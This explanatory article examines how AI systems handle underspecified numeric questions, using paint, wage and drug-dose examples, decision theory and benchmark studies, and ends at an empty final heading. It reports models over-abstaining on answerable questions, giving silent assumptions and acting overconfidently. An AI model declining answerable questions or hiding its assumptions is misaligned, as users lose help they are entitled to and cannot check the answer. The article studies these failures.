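# Underspecified quantitative questions: when an AI system should estimate, ask or decline

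## What is missing when a question about a quantity cannot be answered as asked?

An underspecified question leaves out a fact or assumption (sometimes a few) that its answer depends on and that would be enough to settle it. In "How many litres of paint do I need for my living room?", this missing premise is the area of the walls. Anyone who knows the area can work out the answer in seconds.

People now put such questions to AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. The system may give a number anyway, ask for the area, or say it cannot tell. These replies differ in how useful they are and how much trouble they cause when wrong.

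### The paint question and its possible replies

Calculating how much paint a room needs is simple. Valspar's *How much paint do I need?*, a paint maker's guide, tells customers to measure the walls, subtract the doors and windows, multiply by the number of coats (usually two) and divide by the coverage printed on the tin, which is 10 square metres per litre for Valspar's own paint. The *Paint Calculator* from Wickes, a British hardware chain, also uses two coats and 10 square metres per litre, but adds 10% for wastage. Without the wastage, the number of litres is the wall area in square metres divided by 5. A room of 5 by 4 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling has about 45 square metres of wall and needs 9 litres.

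A system that does not know the room can reply in at least seven ways:

| Reply | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "You need 9 litres." |
| Stated-assumption estimate | "About 9 litres, if the room is 5 by 4 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling and gets two coats." |
| Range | "Somewhere between 6 and 12 litres, taking the walls to be 30 to 60 square metres." |
| Conditional formula | "Wall area in square metres divided by 5, for two coats." |
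| Clarifying question | "What is the total area of the walls?" |
| Looking the fact up | "8.4 litres", after reading the dimensions off a floor plan in the user's files |
| Declining | "I can't say how much paint you need." |

A silent assumption and a stated-assumption estimate can rest on the same invented room, but the user can check the assumption only if it is stated. Someone with 70 square metres of wall, who needs 14 litres, can see that the stated assumption does not fit, but cannot tell this from a bare "9 litres". *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI systems handle everyday tasks, gives a similar case in which a traveller who relies on public transport books a room based on an itinerary and only later finds that the itinerary assumes a car.

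Real replies often mix these types. In two sentences, a system can offer 9 litres for a typical room, add the formula and ask for the area. But researchers who classify replies usually want to give each one a single label. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five labels: silent hallucination (a silent assumption), explicit assumption, conditional formulation, active elicitation (a clarifying question) and abstention. It has no separate label for giving a range or looking something up.

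### A definition

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether models can pick the right clarifying question, bases its definition of an underspecified problem on constraint satisfaction problems, a standard form in computer science. Such a problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, constraints that link the variables, assignments (the values already known) and a target (the variable to solve for). It is underspecified if and only if the constraints and assignments together do not yield the target's value.

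In a school arithmetic example from QuestBench, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Let x₀ be the number of eggs at the start, x₁ the number she ate and y the number she has now. The problem gives one constraint, y = x₀ − x₁, and one assignment, x₁ = 1. Together they give y = x₀ − 1, which leaves y unknown, since it could be 0 or 11. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would also make the target known. Here {x₀} is sufficient, but {x₁} is not, because its value is already given and y is still unknown. The smallest sufficient set has one member, so asking Janet one question is enough. QuestBench contains only problems that one such question can resolve, but the models of early 2025 still did much worse on its logic and planning problems than on its school arithmetic.

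The paint question is missing more than it appears to. The number of litres needed is n × W / c, where W is the wall area, n is the number of coats and c is the coverage, and the user has given none of the three. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases. Under its definition, a target is known when every assignment that is still possible gives it the same value, and the degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest sufficient set. The paint question has k = 3, which falls to 1 only for someone who has already assumed two coats and 10 square metres per litre, the assumptions behind the formula "wall area divided by 5". The coverage assumption is not safe. According to the Australian consumer organisation Choice, most paints claim a maximum coverage of 16 square metres per litre, but some claim as little as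 8 to 10. Two coats on 45 square metres of wall could therefore take anywhere from 5.6 to 11.3 litres.

Whether a fact is missing also depends on how precise an answer the user wants. If the question is how many five-litre tins to buy, then on the usual two assumptions every wall area above 25 and up to 50 square metres gives the same answer, two tins, so a user who can say "roughly 30 to 45" has said enough. *LHAW* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps using tools. It removes information from a task and runs agents on what is left. If the agents consistently fail, the gap is critical to the outcome; other gaps prove benign. This is a looser test than the logical one, because an agent can also succeed by guessing the missing detail correctly.

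Under a second definition, from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a premise is missing if the full set of premises allows exactly one valid answer and the set without that premise does not. If James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week, but without the length of the sprint the total cannot be determined. Much of the research uses this definition to make test questions by removing premises from ordinary textbook problems. Both definitions are easy to apply to textbook problems because these come with a complete list of the facts that matter. A painting job has no such list. Wickes warns that the condition of the surface affects coverage and that a strong change of colour may need extra coats, and other factors could be added. In practice, somebody has to decide what to take as given before anyone can say what is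 missing.

### Four kinds of gap

The definition shows which variable is unspecified but not who could supply its value, and the choice of reply depends largely on who could supply it. British minimum pay illustrates each kind of gap. The figures come from *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026) by the Low Pay Commission, the public body that advises the government on the rates.

Sometimes the missing piece is **a fact the user knows**. A worker asks, "What will I earn a week on the minimum wage?" and does not mention the hours. At the April 2026 rate of £12.71 for workers aged 21 and over, 20 hours bring £254.20 and 35 hours bring £444.85. The system can resolve this by asking for the hours, or by giving a formula that the worker can use without another exchange. It can also estimate pay for a 35-hour week if the reply states the 35 hours. It usually cannot look up the hours unless it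 can read the worker's payslips or calendar. The wall area is also a fact of this kind, though the user may have to measure the wall first.

The missing piece may be a fact that the system can look up. Suppose a worker on the UK minimum wage asks what they will earn for 35 hours but doesn't give the hourly rate. It would be strange to ask for the rate, because the government publishes it. A system with a search tool can look it up, and one without can use the rate it learned in training and say so. That rate may be out of date. The previous rate of £12.21 gives £427.35, and if the reply doesn't state the rate, the user has no sign of the error. The system may also need to ask for the worker's age, because the rate for workers aged 18 to 20 is only £10.85.

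**An unclear definition or reading.** The same worker asks how much more a week the April rise will bring. Before tax, the rise is 50 pence an hour, or £17.50 for 35 hours, an increase of 4.1%. The commission calculates that a single person working full time gains £11.90 a week in take-home pay, or 3.3%. Both numbers are correct because the question is ambiguous. An ambiguous question has several readings, each of which may have its own determinate answer, and a search helps only after the reading is fixed. The system can ask which reading the user means, pick one and name it, or give both numbers with their labels, which is often quicker than asking.

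Li, Kim and Wang place ambiguity at the stage where someone turns the words into variables and constraints, and underspecification afterwards, when a particular problem turns out to have no solution as it stands. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" more broadly, for any question whose interpretation is open. Their four types include an unclear reference (which championship?) and an unclear standard (richest by what measure?). They classed between 16% and just over half of the questions in four well-known test sets as underspecified in this sense, so their figures are little guide to how often a number is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues hold that ambiguity tends to show in the wording, whereas a missing premise does not show there at all. This seems too simple for quantities, since an ambiguous question such as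 "How much more will I get?" can read as perfectly clear.

Sometimes nobody knows the quantity yet. In April 2026 a worker might have asked what the minimum wage would be a year later, a number that neither the user nor any website could supply. The commission could only estimate the rate that would keep the wage at two-thirds of median hourly earnings. It gave a range of £13.02 to £13.34, with a central estimate of £13.18, and warned that the figures should be treated with more caution than usual. An AI system could have passed on that range or declined to answer, but a clarifying question would not have helped. Cominetti (2026) reports in *It's good to be flexible* that the government had set the rate at £13.21 by the end of October, and from then on anyone could look it up.

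Other quantities remain unknown for decades, and estimates of them change in the meantime. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported a United Nations projection that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Ten years earlier, the UN had estimated only about a 30% chance that it would peak this century.

How often each kind of gap occurs depends heavily on the setting. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from a test in which AI agents do customer service for a shop and an airline. The missing information was in databases, rules and booking systems in 89.1% of the steps, and it had to come from the user in only 10.9%. An agent wastes a passenger's time by asking for a ticket number it could look up, but it can't look up what the passenger means by a "later" flight.

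People leave different kinds of information out of research questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and found 176 cases in which the final version of a query held information that the first version lacked. The missing information included a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Scope and preferences are for the asker to settle, so a system that treats every gap as a reason to search would serve these researchers badly, though three people are a small sample.

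### Abstaining, declining and refusing

Researchers often use the word "abstention" for several different kinds of reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test built around unanswerable questions, counts any reply that refrains from answering directly, whether it says "I don't know", adds a caveat, asks for clarification or answers only part of the question. In one of its examples, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. "How heavy is she?" and "I can't answer that" both count as abstention, although only the first helps the owner get an answer.

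An AI system declines, in the narrow sense, when it replies that the question has no answer as it stands and offers no number, formula or question. Tong and colleagues use "abstention" in roughly this sense. A model that always asked for the dog's weight would have an abstention rate of zero in their study and a perfect rate in the other, which counts such questions as abstention. A system over-abstains when it declines a question it could answer, as when the user has given the wall area, number of coats and paint coverage and it still gives no number.

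*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" more broadly still, to include refusals because of potential harm. A question refused for that reason may be fully specified. Someone who asks for the lethal dose of a named poison for a 70-kilogram adult has left nothing out, and no further fact would make a careful system more willing to reply. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety refusals because they want to test reasoning about uncertainty.

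### Terms for models and measurements

In many abstention methods, the system estimates how likely its answer is to be right and withholds the answer if that confidence is below a threshold. This is called selective prediction, and it is meant to reduce errors among the answers the system does give. It works well only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct, and about 80% of its 80% ranges contain the true value. However, confidence is poorly suited to detecting a missing premise, as the survey points out for unanswerable questions in general. For example, a model can be rightly certain that 45 divided by 5 is 9 but have no grounds for the 45.

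In decision theory, the value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if a person learns a fact before deciding. Someone about to buy paint gains a lot from knowing the exact wall area, while someone who only wonders whether the paint will cost tens or thousands of pounds gains almost nothing.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out long working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In answer-only reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known answer to a fully specified problem. Because these problems have no missing premises, the model is never rewarded for asking for one.

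Finally, most of the studies use a model judge, a language model that classifies or grades another model's output, to label thousands of replies. The judge in AbstentionBench was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, and the one that Song and colleagues chose agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 84% of 364 cases. Errors at these rates can easily obscure a difference of five percentage points between two models, though they hardly matter when the difference is fifty.

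## How can the costs of error and of asking decide the reply?

One way to choose among the replies is to estimate the average loss each would cause the user and pick the reply with the smallest loss. This loss includes the harm from mistakes, weighted by their likelihood, and the time and effort the reply demands from the user. The simplest results deal only with answering and withholding an answer. To include clarifying questions, decision theorists calculate the value of the missing information.

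### Answering or withholding

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should withhold an answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "faulty" or "sound" for parts on a production line. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule in its modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs c, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If the most likely category has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should answer only if 1 − p is less than c, which means p must be above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only if p is above 80%. The exact probability isn't needed as long as it is clear whether p is above this threshold, since the classifier would give the same answer at 88% as at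 96%.

For numbers, the size of the error matters too. In *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) penalize each prediction by the square of its error and each withheld prediction by a fixed amount, λ. The best prediction is then the mean of the possible values, given everything the system knows about the case. Its expected penalty is the variance of those values, called the conditional variance. The system should give a number if this variance is at most λ and withhold it otherwise.

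Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the living room having 30, 45 or 60 square metres of wall. On the usual assumptions about coats and coverage, the user needs 6, 9 or 12 litres of paint. The mean is 9 litres and the variance is 0.25 × 3² + 0.25 × 3² = 4.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 litres. The system should answer "9 litres" unless the user would rather have no answer than one that is off by about 2.1 litres.

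Denis and colleagues admit that λ is hard to choose, partly because it doesn't directly control how often the system withholds an answer. They prefer to fix the share of withheld cases in advance, say at one in ten, and to withhold those with the largest variance. This would suit a clinic whose doctors have time to review one scan in ten, but it wouldn't help someone who has only one room to paint.

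Neither rule fits the paint question well. Squared error penalises three litres too many and three litres too few equally, although the first leaves a spare tin and the second leaves a wall half-painted. Both rules also treat the uncertainty as fixed, when the user could remove it by measuring the walls.

### What a question is worth

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory of the value of information in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in 1966. To value a question, the system first finds the action that looks best now and its expected value, V(now). Then it goes through the answers the user might give. For each answer y, it finds the action that would be best after hearing y, and the expected value of that action, V(y). The value of the question is

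VoI = Σ p(y) × V(y) − V(now)

where p(y) is the probability of answer y and Σ stands for the sum over all the answers. The system should ask only if the result is greater than the cost of asking.

In the paint example, suppose each leftover litre costs £10 and running short costs a flat £30, for a second trip to the shop and a late finish. The table gives the loss in each case.

| Litres bought | Needs 6 (probability 0.25) | Needs 9 (probability 0.5) | Needs 12 (probability 0.25) | Expected loss |
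|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £0 | £30 | £30 | £22.50 |
| 9 | £30 | £0 | £30 | £15 |
| 12 | £60 | £30 | £0 | £30 |

Without more information, 9 litres is the best purchase, with an expected loss of £15. A user who reports the wall area can buy the right amount and lose nothing. Knowing the wall area is therefore worth £15, and no question about the room can be worth more. If the user would rather accept that expected loss than spend ten minutes measuring, the system should not ask.

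A rougher question can be the better choice. Suppose the system asks whether the room is unusually large, and only people with 60 square metres of wall say yes. They buy 12 litres and lose nothing. The others still buy 9 litres and lose £10 on average, because one in three of them needs only 6. This halves the overall expected loss to £7.50, so the question is worth £7.50. The user can answer it without measuring, which makes it better than the exact question whenever the user would pay more than £7.50 to avoid measuring.

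*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for AI systems that offer help, points out that a question has no positive value if its answer changes neither the system's beliefs nor what the available actions are worth.

The condition in *Proactive Service Agents* could be looser, because an answer can change the probabilities and still be useless. Suppose houses and flats are equally common, and the system asks which one the user lives in. "House" moves the three probabilities to 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, and "flat" moves them to 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, but 9 litres is the best purchase in both cases.

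A system that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most would waste the user's time on such questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) measured this on ambiguous factual questions in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty came close to their value-of-information method in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

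The loss from declining depends on what the user then decides, because they still have to buy paint. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) make this point in *Predict Responsibly* about programs that pass difficult cases to a person, where the loss from passing on a case is the loss from that person's decision. If a program is bad at spotting unpigmented melanomas but the doctor is even worse, the program should give its verdict even when it is uncertain. Chow's fixed cost c is the special case in which the loss from the person's decision is always the same.

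For the paint question, declining is better than estimating only if the user's own guess would lose less than £15 on average. A cautious user who buys 12 litres loses £30. A decorator who guesses correctly nine times in ten, and otherwise runs short, loses only £3 on average. But the decorator could ignore an estimate of "about 9 litres for 45 square metres of wall", so declining is better for them only if the number would mislead them.

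### Formula, question or correction

A conditional formula can save the user as much money as a clarifying question. If the reply is "wall area in square metres divided by 5", a user who measures the walls and divides correctly buys the right amount and saves the full £15. The user has to measure either way, but with the formula they don't have to type in the area and wait for a second reply, so the formula is the better choice when the calculation is a single division.

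Asking for the missing value is better than giving a formula when the formula is hard to use. Suppose someone asks for the monthly payment on a £200,000 mortgage at 5% and leaves out the term. The payment is P × r × (1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1), where P is the loan, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. Most borrowers would rather say "25 years" and get back "£1,169" than work through this themselves.

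Asking also tends to be better than giving a formula when many facts are missing. A full formula for paint would have at least six variables, and the user would have to find a value for each. A system that asks can start with the most important fact and stop once the remaining ones could no longer change the number of tins.

People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. If participants didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to list everything when the menu was short and ask a clarifying question when it was long. Listing everything is like giving a formula, because it covers every case and leaves the customer to pick out the relevant part.

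In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask a question before carrying out a request. Any uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, while the risk of a more serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cupboard, raised it by only about 4.

The system can often answer first and let the user correct it. If it says "About 9 litres, for 45 square metres of wall", users with larger or smaller rooms can correct the area before they buy paint. If half of them do, the expected loss falls from £15 to £7.50, and users with an average room have nothing more to do.

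Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this into their method by counting what the system would learn from a correction as part of the value of answering. They ran one version of their test in which the system's answer ended the conversation and another in which a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while all the other methods needed more.

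### When no reply can come

A building firm might have a program that reads job sheets at night and orders the materials. One sheet says "living room, two coats" and gives no wall area. A question sent at 3 a.m. is no use until morning, and no use at all if nobody reads the program's messages. The program can search for the area, order paint for an assumed area or leave the line blank. If a blank line means no paint arrives, it costs the same £30 as running short, so ordering 9 litres is better. The program should record the assumed 45 square metres next to the order, where somebody may still catch a mistake before delivery.

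Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse the more common case in which a person replies eventually. Their agents can search for a missing fact, ask for it, or get on with work that does not depend on it. An agent that has asked and is still waiting should search again if

q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time in answering, w is the cost of delay per period, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. The expected wait is 1/a periods, so searching becomes more worthwhile as the person becomes harder to reach. In one of their examples the person is available half the time, and the agent should give up after five failed searches. If the person were available only one period in twenty, the same formula would give eight.

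An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it loses no time waiting for the answer. In the paper's example, an agent that still has to compute delivery costs should ask the purchasing manager about an unstated deadline straight away, while an agent with nothing left to do should check past orders first. When several agents share one manager, each question also delays the others. A policy that accounts for this cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

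### From paint to a drug dose

Suppose the dog in AbstentionBench's prednisone question weighs 20, 30 or 40 kilograms, again with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose is 100, 150 or 200 milligrams, so the relative uncertainty is the same as for the wall area. Suppose also that an overdose costs £2,000, an underdose £200, and calling the vet instead of giving a dose £50. These costs are invented, but an overdose would cost far more than the other two under almost any realistic figures.

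The lowest dose is now a better guess than the middle one. Its expected cost is £150, compared with £550 for the middle dose of 150 milligrams, which has a one-in-four chance of being an overdose and a one-in-four chance of being too little. Calling the vet costs £50, less than either. If the owner can weigh the dog, the system should ask for the weight, which saves the cost of the call. Otherwise, it should decline to name a dose and send the owner to the vet.

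Giving the owner a formula also becomes less attractive. If one owner in a hundred misplaces the decimal point and gives too much, the average cost is £20 per owner, compared with 30 pence for the same error rate in the paint sum, where each mistake costs £30. Answering first and waiting for a correction is also a poor plan, because a correction is no use once the dog has swallowed the tablets.

### A test with Twenty Questions

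Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the theory into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean or want.
2. It drafts a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had heard that answer.
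4. The program computes the value of each question with the formula above and subtracts a fixed cost per question.
5. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again. If not, the program takes the action with the highest expected value.

They tried this on four tasks. Two were versions of the game Twenty Questions. In one, the model had to identify which of 100 animals was the answer, for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to identify which of 15 illnesses a patient had, for a reward of 10. In the third, the model saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict the next. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details such as size and colour removed.

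The other methods never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, left the decision to the model, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The combined score for the two guessing games adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the new method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The new method got 76% of the animals and 78% of the illnesses right, compared with 59% and 65% for the threshold.

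Two games show where the difference comes from. In the diagnosis game, the model with a 90% threshold wrongly settled on irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, while the new method asked thirteen and correctly chose constipation. In the animal game, the new method correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, while the threshold method went on to seventeen.

The advantage is less clear than these scores suggest. The best threshold was the highest of the three listed in the results, so a stricter one might have done better. Asking 20 questions every time (10 for the diagnosis) scored 14.40, slightly more than the new method, because each question lowered the score so little. At a question cost of 0.05, the new method beat every rival, scoring 9.10 against 8.30 for the best of them. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions,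 but they seem to count small shortfalls, like the one against 14.40, as matches.

The method failed most clearly when the cost per question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored about zero. The method asks only when it expects to gain, so with correct probabilities it could not do worse on average than never asking. The model must have overestimated the value of the answers.

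### Where the probabilities and costs come from

In these experiments the language model supplied the probabilities, but the researchers set the rewards, the cost of asking a question and the list of possible actions. Somebody who asks a chatbot about paint specifies none of these. One can object that the system then has to make up every number, and that the calculation only makes a guess look precise.

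For many questions the numbers can be quite wrong without changing the reply. In the paint example, 9 litres remains the best purchase as long as 45 square metres is likelier than 30 and the chance of 60 is below one half. With the original probabilities, it remains the best for any cost of running short between £15 and £90. If measuring is £5 worth of trouble, asking pays whenever there is more than a one-in-six chance that the area is not 45 square metres, and the system put that chance at one in two. As with Chow's rule, the system only has to be on the right side of the threshold. (Whether it should put probabilities on such things at all is a separate dispute.)

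A system that answers only above a fixed confidence threshold implies a penalty for errors, even if nobody has chosen one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and withholding scores zero. Answering then scores at least as well as withholding, on average, only if the system's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of 90% therefore treats an error as nine times as bad as a right answer is good, whether the question is about paint or drug doses. It is better to set the penalty openly, where a developer or user can change it.

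Leaving the whole decision to the model has worked badly with the models tested so far. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models kept answering nearly everything. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that models from 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions even when an answer could lose a point and never gain one. When the same models faced those payoffs as a plain gamble, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out the payoffs but failed to apply that reasoning while also answering a question.

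Models also react too weakly to costs when they choose a quantity. In the newsvendor problem, a textbook relative of the paint purchase, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, and unsold goods and missed sales have different costs. *AIM-Bench* (2025) uses this problem to test language models as inventory managers. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4 ordered about 182 units on average when the best order was 225, and 175 when the best order was 75. People made the same kind of mistake, but they cut their orders to 134 in the second case.

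These results are a reason not to leave the arithmetic to the model. Wu and colleagues improved decisions in high-risk settings by using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the expected value, though this slightly lowered scores when penalties for errors were low. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to each model's stated confidence outside the model. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in their table. GPT-5 nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale that adjusts for penalty size.

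All ten still scored below zero, the score a system would get by never answering. The models were so overconfident that even with the correct rule they gave too many wrong answers. Estimating the size of a living room is easier than answering a very hard exam, and a mistake does less harm. But for a drug dose, where one error can do more harm than many good answers do good, a developer may do better with a fixed rule that the system must have the patient's weight before it names a dose.

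## Is a rough number better than no number?

To weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question, a system needs probabilities for the size of a room it knows nothing about. Some people object to making up such numbers. They can also object to an answer such as "about 9 litres", because the user may take it for knowledge the system doesn't have. Others reply that the user will buy paint with or without an estimate. The dispute is older than chatbots, and much of it has been about other subjects, such as a particle collider and the US federal budget.

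### The case for rough numbers

Alexander (2013), a psychiatrist and blogger, recalls in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* a class in which the teacher supposed that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down in a given month. A student refused to put any number on it because the number would be made up. Alexander agrees that it is made up but thinks it is still informative, since a 5% chance of a breakdown is very different from a 99% chance. If the true figure is 20%, a guess of 5% is wrong by a factor of four but still better than a number drawn at random between 0 and 100.

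Alexander takes another objection more seriously, that intuition might do better than arithmetic on invented inputs. He answers with a well-known problem about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, while about 950 are healthy and test positive. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but Alexander says most doctors intuitively put it at about 80%.

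Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and has to guess. A guess of 3%, three times too high, gives a result of 20%. Even with a guess of 10%, the calculation gives 48%, which is badly wrong but still closer to the truth than the intuitive answer. Intuition can also ignore scale. In one experiment that Alexander mentions, people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

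Fermi estimation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, produces a rough number by splitting a quantity into parts that are easier to guess. Working through the parts can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the total. Suppose somebody first guesses that the living room needs 25 litres of paint. If a litre covers 10 square metres and the walls get two coats, that is enough for 125 square metres of wall. With a 2.5-metre ceiling, the walls would have a total length of 50 metres. A square room would then be 12.5 metres on each side, and few living rooms are that big.

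Splitting also lets some errors cancel. If an estimate is the product of three guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the errors could multiply to a factor of 3.4. If they are independent, the typical error is only about a factor of 2 (1.5 to the power √3). Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way. Somebody who grew up in a large house may overestimate the length, width and height of the room.

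### Numbers that come from nowhere

A precise figure suggests that somebody measured something. People told that a computer has "a fairly small chance" of breaking down will take this as a hunch, but if told "5%", they may think it comes from the manufacturer's records. Similarly, "9.2 litres" sounds as if someone calculated it for a real room.

Yudkowsky makes this objection in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), although he firmly believes in probability theory. His rule is "Numbers should come from numbers", and his main example is an argument against switching on the Large Hadron Collider. A conference speaker estimated a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the safety papers contained an error, and the same chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying these minimums gives one in a million, or an expected 6,700 deaths among the 6.7 billion people alive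 in 2008, which sounds like a good reason to leave the collider off.

Yudkowsky objects that neither figure came from data. A new safety paper could not have lowered them, because it might also contain an error. He would rather debate whether, as a general rule, to ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe with certainty. That question reminds people of past experiments and of what would be lost under such a ban.

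The two essays partly agree. Yudkowsky accepts that "any numerical founding at all" is probably better than a vague feeling, and that putting feelings into numbers can reveal inconsistencies. Alexander accepts that calculations with invented numbers can go badly wrong, for example by persuading somebody to give everything to a cult that promises a large enough reward, so he treats the calculation as a second opinion alongside intuition. They still disagree about what to do when there is no data at all, in which case Yudkowsky would use words like "maybe" and "probably" instead of numbers.

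An estimate for paint passes Yudkowsky's test because people have measured plenty of living rooms and paint makers publish coverage rates. Most everyday estimates of quantities pass too. The objection is stronger when a chatbot gives a user's new café a 70% chance of surviving without knowing anything about the café or looking up how often cafés close. Yudkowsky's alternative also depends on having good intuition. A ball player catches a ball better without calculating where it will land, and an experienced decorator may judge a room well at a glance, but someone who asks a chatbot about paint probably can't.

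### Assumptions chosen for the answer

Even a number calculated from other numbers can mislead, because somebody has to choose the assumptions. The economist Charles Manski has for decades criticised "incredible certitude", which means giving an exact prediction that depends on assumptions too strong to be believable. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes research as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

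In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation, predicted that President Obama's health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that the reform would raise them by $562 billion. The figures were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Holtz-Eakin started from different assumptions and did not claim to have found an arithmetic error.

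Two studies from the 1990s differed just as widely on what it would cost to cut American cocaine consumption by 1%. The RAND Corporation put the cost at $783 million a year for controls in the producing countries and $34 million for treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting the drug near its source could achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions. The head of the White House drug office cited the first study in favour of treatment, and the chairman of a congressional subcommittee cited the second in favour of interception. A National Research Council committee led by Manski concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

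When assumptions make this much difference, an analyst can start from the conclusion and look for assumptions that produce it. Manski calls this advocacy. A paint shop's chatbot could do the same by assuming 60 square metres of wall so that it can recommend 12 litres. Stating the assumption would do little to protect a user who can't picture 60 square metres.

Showing what other reasonable assumptions would give helps more, because readers can then see which assumption to argue about. Manski and Daniel Nagin did this with records of young offenders in Utah. Without any assumption about how judges choose sentences, the records supported only weak conclusions. If judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely, the records suggest that confining every offender would lead to more crime than confining none. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the records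 suggest the opposite.

Defenders of single numbers reply that people want them. In a story that Manski thinks may be apocryphal, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Another economist told Manski, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." But British officials seem able to use ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities since 1996, and the government asks for a low, a high and a central estimate of the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

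Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, finds little evidence that people can't cope with uncertainty. Clinical psychologists describe an intolerance of uncertainty, but they link it to an anxiety disorder that only about 3% to 7% of people ever have. Manski accepts that accounts need single figures, since two parties to a payment have to agree on the amount. For other purposes, treating one figure as the truth is a problem because it removes any reason to find out more, so a user who believes "9 litres" will not bother to measure the walls.

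### What the data show without an assumption

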